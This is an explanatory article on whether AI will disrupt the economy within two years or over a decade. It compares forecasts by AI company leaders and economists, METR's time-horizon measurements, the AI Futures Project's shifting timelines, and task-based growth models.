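# Will AI disrupt the economy within two years or over a decade? The forecasts, the evidence and Kurzweil's record

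## The two forecasts and the terms needed to compare them

Economists, forecasters and the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how soon it will change output, jobs and wages on a large scale. The near-term view is that large disruption will arrive within about one or two years. The decade view is that comparable disruption will take roughly ten years or more, even if AI itself improves fast. The economy has so far behaved fairly normally. In May 2026, three and a half years after the chatbot ChatGPT appeared, Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, described growth in gross domestic product (GDP) as average and put unemployment under 5 percent. Part of the disagreement comes from people using the word "disruption" for different events.

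### The near-term view and the decade view

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, made the best-known near-term claim. He said in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and drive unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. In The New York Times' *Anthropic's Chief on A.I.* (February 2026), he described the change as "happening over low single digit numbers of years". The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas, citing the same newspaper that month, report in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) that Amodei thinks AI could push economic growth to something like 10 to 15 percent a year.

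The jobs claim only partly fits the near-term view. Counted from the interview, it covers May 2026 to May 2030, so a jump in unemployment in 2029 would still support Amodei's forecast. The message has also changed. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in May 2026 that Amodei was changing the narrative. In July, according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. In late November, *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) again gave the horizon as the next five years, and if that period restarts each time the claim is repeated, its deadline will never arrive.

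Other people close to the AI companies have named higher growth figures, and Moll and Imas collect several. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more in the decade ahead. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to allow for doublings of the economy in the 2030s. Both forecasts concern the coming decade, and neither requires a boom in 2027. For the next one or two years, the more specific claims are about jobs and what AI will be able to do.

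On the other side, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in the 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that AI is a technology like electricity, the car and the internet, and that its effects will probably unfold as theirs did. Moll and Imas call economic growth above 10 percent a year "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline.

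### Capability forecasts and impact forecasts

A timeline is a forecast of when a capability or an economic effect will arrive. A capability forecast gives a date by which AI systems will be able to do some kind of work. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made one when he gave a 60 percent chance that AI able to improve itself will arrive by 2028, a figure Thompson quotes. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also makes capability forecasts, including dates for the automation of AI research. An impact forecast gives a date by which output, jobs, wages or prices will have changed. Amodei's forecast about half of entry-level jobs is an example.

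Diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use by firms and people, comes between a new capability and its economic effect. A company can release a system this spring that reviews contracts, but law firms may still take years to trust it, settle who is liable for its errors and reorganize the work of junior staff around it. The savings show up in national statistics only after that. So when an economic effect depends on a new capability, it can't begin before the capability arrives, but knowing the arrival date is little help in predicting how long the later steps will take.

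Someone can therefore hold a short timeline for capability and a long one for impact without contradiction. Moll and Imas, for example, describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI and think the explosion of capabilities that technologists predicted is already happening, yet they expect single-digit growth.

Many economists now hold some version of this combination. In a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026, the average economist gave a 61 percent chance to "moderate or rapid" AI progress by 2030. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026) explains the phrase as AI that independently does tasks that now take skilled people days. The working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports the full results for five groups: academic economists, employees at AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the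 general public. The median respondent in every group, including AI company employees, expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and US growth of 2.5 percent a year. That is above typical baseline forecasts of 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run, but far below 10 to 15 percent.

### Three meanings of "large disruption"

Even an impact forecast is vague until it specifies a measure. The usual one is GDP growth. Others are unemployment, or the number of jobs lost, and labor's share of income, the part of national income that goes to workers as pay rather than to the owners of capital. The three can move separately. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei warned of high GDP growth together with high unemployment, a combination the world has never seen, according to Chiang's notes in *Read With Me*.

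*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, shows how much the measures can differ. Its model divides the economy into cognitive occupations (managers, professionals, sales and office staff), whose tasks AI can take over, and all other occupations. Korinek, Jones and colleagues ran it with three sets of assumptions about how much AI can do, how widely firms use it, how much it speeds up the work and how easily displaced workers find other jobs. The results for the start of 2030 are as follows.

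| US economy in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, percent a year | 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
| Unemployment, percent | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |
| Cognitive employment, percent change since mid-2026 | 0 | −0.5 | −3.9 | −21.5 |
| Labor's share of income, percent | 60.0 | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |

Whether AI has disrupted the economy in the "substantial" column depends on the measure. It has by growth, since 5.4 percent beats the best year of the dot-com boom, which was 4.7 percent in 1999. It hardly has by unemployment, since a rate of 4.6 percent is far below the peaks of the last two recessions. Unemployment stays that low because most people in the model who leave office work find jobs elsewhere. The change in labor's share of national income is very large. It falls about four percentage points in four years, only slightly less than it fell in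 the four decades after 1980.

Only the "extreme" column meets both of Amodei's figures, double-digit growth and double-digit unemployment. In that column, GDP is 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI, but workers' total income is almost exactly the same because labor's share of GDP falls from about 60 percent to 45 percent (0.45 × 1.32 is about 0.60). Owners of capital receive the whole gain. Wages for cognitive work, such as an office manager's, end up 11.5 percent below their path without AI, while other wages, such as an electrician's, end up about 34 percent above it.

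AI can also cause disruption without much growth. If firms use it widely but it makes the work only slightly more productive, workers can lose a lot of income while GDP barely changes. Different measures of jobs can lead to different conclusions. In August 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab announced that researchers had found no widespread displacement of workers, but that an AI employment gap for young workers had widened to 19 percent.

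Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios, and they leave out robotics, recessions and financial crashes. Almost all of the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027. If that timing is roughly right, ordinary economic figures in 2026 and 2027 would be about as consistent with severe disruption later as with little disruption.

### What a growth rate means

Growth rates compound and are hard to judge intuitively. Moll and Imas suggest first deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the yearly growth rate needed to get there. If income multiplies by *M* over *T* years, the yearly growth rate is *M* to the power 1/*T*, minus 1. Doubling in 15 years requires growth of 2^(1/15) − 1, or 4.7 percent a year. A tenfold rise requires 10^(1/15) − 1, or 16.6 percent a year. The same formula gives the other rows here.

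| Growth per year | Income after 15 years (today = 1) | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.3 | 35 |
| 4.7 percent | 2 | 15 |
| 10 percent | 4.2 | 7.3 |
| 16.6 percent | 10 | 4.5 |
| 30 percent | 51 | 2.6 |

The baseline that Moll and Imas offer as the sober alternative is a big claim. With growth of 4 to 5 percent a year, income roughly doubles by the early 2040s. The economist Diane Coyle notes in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) that the spread of broadband through the United States in the late 1990s lifted yearly growth by roughly one point, to around 5 percent. An economist on the decade view may therefore be forecasting growth similar to that of the late 1990s for 15 years without a break.

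A delay raises the growth rate needed afterwards. If growth stays at 2 percent for five years while firms work out how to use AI, the economy must then grow about 6.1 percent a year for ten years to double income by year 15. A tenfold rise would need almost 25 percent a year. Anyone who expects both slow diffusion and a vastly richer world by 2041 must therefore also expect a period of very fast growth before then.

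Growth this fast is called "explosive growth." Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) defines it as growth at least ten times faster than today's. Other writers set the threshold at 15 or 30 percent a year. Amodei's 10 to 15 percent is at or just below the lowest of these thresholds.

### Cunningham's collection of forecasts

Tom Cunningham, an economist at the AI evaluation organization METR, gathered published growth forecasts for 2025 to 2035 in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) and sorted them into two groups, "AI insiders" and "economists and institutionalists". Most of the economists expect AI to add 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points to yearly growth, while most of the insiders expect it to add 3 to 30. Ten of the fourteen entries in his table of research papers are at 1.5 points or below. The lowest, 0.07, comes from Daron Acemoglu, an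 MIT economist and Nobel laureate.

Each side has exceptions. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh have an entry of 18 points, but it describes one of several scenarios they present, in which machines take over all work within 20 years. Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek reach 2.8 points in their most optimistic projection. Among the insiders, the research group Epoch AI built the model behind the highest entry, 30 points, but the model's lead author, Ege Erdil, has written that he does not personally expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

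The entries also measure different things. Acemoglu's figure is for total factor productivity (TFP), the growth in output that does not come from more labor or capital. The investment bank Goldman Sachs forecast labor productivity, which is output per hour worked. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* points out that Epoch AI modeled the output of the whole world and the consultancy McKinsey modeled productivity in 47 countries. The International Monetary Fund's figure of 0.2 points is for Europe over five years.

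The choice of measure changes the number even within a single study. Economists at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, forecast that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 points a year to TFP growth in the United States, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to labor productivity growth. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements assumed 1.5 extra points of productivity growth a year and projected GDP almost 30 percent higher after ten years, which is why Cunningham lists their forecast as 2.5 points a year.

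The forecasts also cover different periods. Goldman Sachs expects its 1.5 points over the ten years *after* businesses have widely adopted AI. Its analysts note that past productivity booms began about 20 years after the breakthrough, when roughly half of businesses had adopted the technology. Plotting the figure for 2025 to 2035 therefore puts the gain earlier than Goldman Sachs does.

These differences in measure are too small to explain the gap between the forecasts. In these examples, switching from TFP to labor productivity, or from productivity to GDP, less than doubles a forecast, while an insider's forecast of 10 points is twenty times a typical economist's forecast of half a point.

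### "We Must Act Now"

The two camps have at least shared a worry about speed since the summer of 2026. On July 13 Cunningham, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and the economist Ajay Agrawal released a short statement with more than 200 signatures, including 16 from Nobel laureates, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported that the statement had nearly 2,000 signatures within days. Silicon Canals lists the economists Acemoglu, Paul Krugman and Ben Bernanke and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun among the signatories. Clark also signed, as did OpenAI's chief financial officer and Google's chief scientist. The company employees signed in their own names, so the statement doesn't bind their employers.

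The signers committed themselves to less on timing than the title suggests. They wrote that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years", which is a hedged forecast of capability. They gave no date for the economic transformation. They said it could be larger than the Industrial Revolution and unfold "over a vastly shorter time frame", but the Industrial Revolution took generations, so a change spread over 15 years would qualify, and people who hold either view could sign the statement. The signers also gave no estimate of net job losses, and economists don't agree on one. In a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists a month earlier, which beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) cites, half expected no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected growth.

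The organizers' comments go further than the text they asked others to sign. Korinek, who is on leave at Anthropic, said that steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt and that AI "may give us only a few years". Michael Spence, one of the Nobel laureates, instead stressed how uncertain the size and timing of the effects remain.

Acemoglu's signature is the most informative because his growth forecast is the lowest in Cunningham's table. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘We are driving in the fog’* that Acemoglu still finds much of the talk about AI and productivity "brainless", but that recent advances have made him more worried about near-term disruption. The two positions are compatible because AI could put many people out of work while adding little to output.

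## Extrapolating AI capabilities: the evidence for one or two years

People who expect disruption within a year or two mostly reason from trends in what AI can do. They take a measure of capability that has grown steadily, decide what level would let AI do some important kind of work, and calculate when the trend will reach it. The most widely used measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

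### How METR measures a time horizon

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They assembled a set of software and research tasks, had people with the relevant expertise do them, and recorded how long each task took. AI systems then attempted the same tasks. The longer a task took the humans, the more often the AI failed, and the researchers fitted a curve to that pattern:

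P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person takes to do a task, and *b* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50 percent time horizon. The 80 percent horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives a chance of 0.8. It is always shorter than *h*, and if *b* is 1, it is a quarter as long. A three-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person three hours, which the system may finish in minutes.

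If researchers repeat this for each new model and plot the results on a logarithmic scale against release dates, the points fall close to a straight line, so the horizon doubles at regular intervals. METR first put the doubling time at about seven months. After METR added longer tasks in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put growth since 2024 at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months, compared with roughly threefold a year before.

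### From a trend to a date

If the horizon is *H* today, the target is *H\** and each doubling takes *d* months, the horizon will reach the target in *d* × log₂(*H\**/*H*) months. If the 80 percent horizon was 3 hours in April 2026 and the target is one working year, about 2,000 hours, the horizon must grow 667-fold, which takes about 9.4 doublings. At four months per doubling, it would reach the target in just over three years, in mid-2029. At seven months per doubling, it would take about five and a half years, until late 2031.

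The target is a judgment. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, used to think that AI would need an 80 percent horizon of three working years to replace a company's programmers. According to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, he cut this to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. Going back to three years would add 1.6 doublings, or about six months on the faster trend.

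METR published new measurements on November 20, 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. If that is a 50 percent horizon, which is METR's usual headline figure, and *b* is about 1, then the 80 percent horizon is about 10 hours. The four-month line in the example also reaches 10 hours in November 2026, while the seven-month line reaches only 6 hours. The new value therefore fits the faster trend better, but it barely changes the projected date.

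| Starting point | Doublings to 2,000 hours | 3.6 months each | 4 months each | 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours at 80 percent, April 2026 | 9.4 | early 2029 | mid-2029 | late 2031 |
| 10 hours at 80 percent, November 2026 | 7.6 | early 2029 | mid-2029 | spring 2031 |
| 40 hours at 50 percent, November 2026 | 5.6 | mid-2028 | autumn 2028 | early 2030 |

Only the last row gives any date within two years, and few employers would hand a year of work to a system that fails half the time. So a steady exponential trend, even the fast one, is not enough to support the near-term view, and forecasts of 2027 depend on the trend speeding up.

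### How far to trust the trend

Errors in the level of the time horizon affect the forecast date far less than errors in its doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis to include the uncertainty in human completion times. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months on the faster trend. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. METR may also have used stronger people for the harder tasks, a bias the reanalysis couldn't test.

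The newest measurements are noisy because METR keeps running out of tasks that are hard enough. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best 50 percent horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, up from about five. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026), Cotra called that forecast much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had already been measured at about 12 hours, although the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

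A tenfold increase in task length also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Growth in the length of tasks AI could do within this easy range exaggerates how much the models improved, but today's best models can do much longer tasks.

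A bigger problem is that the tasks may not resemble real work. Companies train models largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can check the answer. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added more open-ended tasks. In one, the models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

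Sources disagree about how much longer AI's time horizons are on benchmarks than on real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data from OpenAI and Google on what AI does inside those companies. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models as of September, the extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a far smaller gap. It estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, horizons are only 2 or 3 times shorter on typical tasks inside AI companies, and about 20 times longer on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check.

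Part of the disagreement comes from the success rate, which is 50 percent in Redwood's estimate for easily checked tasks and 80 percent in Naam's. OpenAI's agents finish 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). That suggests they would finish half of the tasks that take a person around two hours, which is about ten times the task length at which they would finish 80 percent. Naam also answers the criticism that some real tasks are impossible. If more than a fifth were, no AI could reach 80 percent.

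A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If horizons on real work double every four months, as they do on benchmarks, the gap delays the forecast date by 20 months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If this continues, benchmark trends can't be used to predict when office work will be automated. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

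### Why the curve might bend upward

The argument for faster progress is that AI is getting good at the work that improves AI. If AI makes research *s* times faster, a doubling that used to take *d* months takes *d*/*s*. The resulting better model raises *s* again, so the next doubling takes even less time.

Suppose that in the example above each doubling of the horizon makes research 10 percent faster. The first doubling takes 4 months, the second 3.6 and the third 3.3. The 9.4 doublings then take 26 months instead of 37.5, and the horizon reaches a working year in mid-2028 instead of mid-2029. If this went on forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into 44 months, which is impossible, so something has to slow the loop. The dispute is about whether that happens before or after AI has become far more capable than people.

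Research gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas, which works against the loop. Progress speeds up only if AI's help grows faster than the difficulty. The same condition determines whether economic models with automated research produce explosive growth. METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) noted that some models compress many years of progress into months, but significant disagreement remained.

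Computing power is another limit. AI can write the code for an experiment in an afternoon, but researchers may still have to wait for chips to run it. A common reply is that better researchers get more from the same chips. If about half of past progress came from better algorithms and half from more computing power, then making algorithms improve ten times faster would make total progress about five times faster. This estimate assumes that researchers can find the better algorithms without running many more large experiments.

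Research judgment, often called research taste, means choosing which experiments are worth running. In June 2026, METR (2026) saw Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 make poor choices about what to measure and which information to prioritize in an open-ended research task. In its evaluation of Mythos 5.2, published in November, METR (2026) found that the model had improved substantially on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that it could fully automate AI research and development.

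AI speeds up parts of the work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using one of two Anthropic models that METR assigned at random. People with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment is clean, but it provides little evidence about judgment because the task is scored automatically.

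OpenAI expects the remaining gaps to close soon. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that it had built an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In the same post, OpenAI cautioned that research has many potential bottlenecks and that overall progress probably won't keep up with its figures for code and experiments.

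Progress can also speed up without feedback. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem before answering. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes a sizable share of computing budgets. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026.

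### METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt to measure the feedback loop. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but said that 1.3 times or 3 times would not be surprising.

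The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks. METR estimated that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that a slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 may also have made the later speed-up look larger.

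Faster progress may have causes other than AI. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up by October 2026, and that other factors had played a large role in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

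Outsiders can check only part of this. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not settle the question. For now, the claim of a twofold speed-up depends on a noisy benchmark trend and on trust in METR's judgment.

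### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project has made the most detailed forecasts from these trends. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a story about the near future with numerical forecasts in its appendices. In the story, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. That is faster than its authors' median forecasts. Co-author Eli Lifland put even odds on a superhuman AI programmer by 2030.

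The dates then moved later, and then earlier again. The first three rows below give dates for the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. The last row uses a more demanding milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

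| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

The December dates came from a new model that used METR's time horizons. In April, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5, because newly tested models had stayed on the faster trend. They also gave some weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting early automation of AI research.

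By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead trusted time horizons less. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they wrote that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They preferred to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that uplift was 2, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would need an uplift of 20. On those guesses, the part above 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Kokotajlo's overall median was six months earlier because it also drew on the other methods. The uncertainty was wide. Lifland gave a 10 percent chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027 and a 10 percent chance of none before October 2070.

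The METR report brought the largest change. Five days after it appeared, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the historical rate. (As a rough check, 80 percent of an extra 0.9 is 0.72, which gives about the same rate.) On this measure, progress was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now think SAR will likely arrive in 2027, and they give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

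They reached the SAR date in several ways.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growing share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the rising speed-up per point of the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that researchers report for themselves | mid-2028 |
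| Run the full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The full model gives a later date if its runs must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026. Several of the methods rely on figures from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent estimates would be.

All of these dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The authors argue that companies are not on track to make such a system safe, and they call for a pause or a large reduction in pace. Brinsa notes that in September Amodei had also called on the industry to slow down. If governments or companies do slow development, a missed date in 2027 will be weak evidence about whether the forecast was technically right.

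### How AI 2027 has done so far

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most of its qualitative predictions were on track. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to about 75 percent based on a preliminary analysis of newer data, and in August they gave a range of 70 to 90 percent.

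Revenue ran slightly ahead. OpenAI was taking in about $20 billion a year, against a predicted $18 billion. Growth in computing power was mostly on pace. Several other items fell behind:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario had 85 percent by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5 percent.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.
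- AI was speeding up AI research less than predicted, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much it helped in early 2025.

The time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the original model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error.

The scenario's rapid phase begins 21 months after publication. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, it would begin after 32 months (21 divided by 0.65), in late 2027, and end in mid-2029. The authors also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030. Even progress well behind the scenario's schedule can therefore lead to dramatic *capabilities* before 2030. But the speed-up of research, which drives the feedback loop, was the item that fell behind because of a lower starting estimate. METR's November estimate mattered so much because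 it reversed that finding.

### Objections to the 2027 forecast

Before the METR report, the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November 2026. Such a surprising result could mean that either the model or the measurement was wrong, and METR's own range allows for a smaller speed-up. If the true pace were 1.3 times the old rate and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, the AI-driven speed-up would be only about 1.24 times. Someone who strongly doubted the 1.7 figure beforehand should usually settle between their earlier expectation and METR's uncertain estimate.

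Lifland and colleagues reply that their conclusion doesn't depend on the full model. Even without any further speedup from automation, extending the recent pace in a straight line gives SAR by about the end of 2027. They looked for reasons why the model had failed but reached no strong conclusion. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they consider it very unlikely that modeling errors would overturn the main result. The straight-line forecast avoids the model's faults, but it still relies on METR's estimate of the recent pace, which could be wrong.

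Self-reports are also weak evidence. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made their coding about 4 times faster on average. A METR study of developers had measured a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times. METR thought those figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. METR (2026) had also found that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. In October, Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, while the company's models were improving at only twice the old rate.

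The paper accepts that employees probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that a constant bias does not affect the growth rate. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the part above 1 grew twelvefold, and it would have grown just as fast if everyone had always exaggerated that part by the same factor. This is a good argument unless people exaggerate more as the tools get more impressive, and there is no independent measurement over the same period to rule that out.

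Lifland's median for an Automated Coder was early 2032 in December 2025, and eleven months later Lifland thought a harder milestone likely in 2027. The forecasters treat such changes as a sign of good faith. They had promised to update in both directions, and they did lengthen their dates before they shortened them. Forecasters should revise their dates when they get surprising evidence. But dates that move by four years or more within one year can easily move back, so a reader should allow for a wider range of dates around 2027 than the word "likely" suggests.

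### From capable AI to a changed economy

These dates are all for capabilities, which would still have to spread through the economy. That holds even for AI that beats top experts, which the November update describes as able to automate all white-collar work. When METR introduced time horizons, in its announcement of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it said it was unclear how fast-rising capabilities translated into real-world impact. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people who share METR's chart as if it showed that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. After a record result for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued that such records won't by themselves persuade large American companies to hand over control.

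The AI Futures Project expects AI itself to close most of the gap. It predicts that automated researchers will soon build systems far more capable than people, and that those systems will speed up chip design, factory construction and the automation of the rest of the economy. Lifland shortened some forecasts to allow for these effects. Adoption would be fast because the systems could reorganize work themselves, so employees would not have to learn to use a new tool. This is a coherent answer to people who point to slow adoption of today's AI, but it depends on the feedback loop producing most of the predicted gains in capability, and it assumes that law, liability and public resistance would cause little delay.

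AI companies are probably the easiest place for AI to change how people work, because the staff build the tools, much of the work has checkable answers, and managers want to automate it. Even there, staff reported a twelvefold speed-up while the pace of progress only doubled. A hospital or an insurer would face more obstacles to turning faster work into more output. If AI that beats top experts arrived at the end of 2027, the economy would have about one year left to change on a large scale before the two-year version of the near-term view proved wrong.

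## Economic growth models: what fast growth requires

Economists use task-based models to study how AI affects output. In these models, the economy's output combines the results of many tasks, such as reviewing contracts, nursing patients and laying bricks. People or machines do each task, whichever costs less. AI raises output by making machines cheaper at some tasks, so that they take over the work (automation), and by making people more productive at others (augmentation).

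Models of this type produced both Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 points of extra growth a year, the lowest in Cunningham's table, and Korinek and Suh's estimate of 18 points. The models differ in how much work AI takes over and how fast, how much the remaining work limits output, and whether AI also does research.

### Acemoglu's estimate

If a task becomes slightly cheaper, the economy's productivity rises by the cost saving multiplied by the task's share of total spending. Economists call this Hulten's theorem. Adding up all the tasks that AI affects gives:

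TFP gain ≈ share of output affected × average cost saving

Acemoglu multiplies two inputs, about 4.6 percent and 15 percent, to get a TFP gain of roughly 0.7 percent over ten years. Korinek's 18 percent covers a single year, so it is about 250 times Acemoglu's annual average. AI Frontiers puts the difference at 25-fold because it compares Korinek's one-year figure with Acemoglu's ten-year figure, which it gives as 0.71 percent.

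The 4.6 percent figure multiplies two shares. According to the explainer *Productivity growth*, AI can affect roughly a fifth of American work tasks, and firms can profitably automate only about a quarter of those soon. On this basis, Acemoglu (2024) concluded that neither economic theory nor the data supported the "exuberant" forecasts of the time, such as McKinsey's 3 to 4 extra percentage points of growth a year until 2040.

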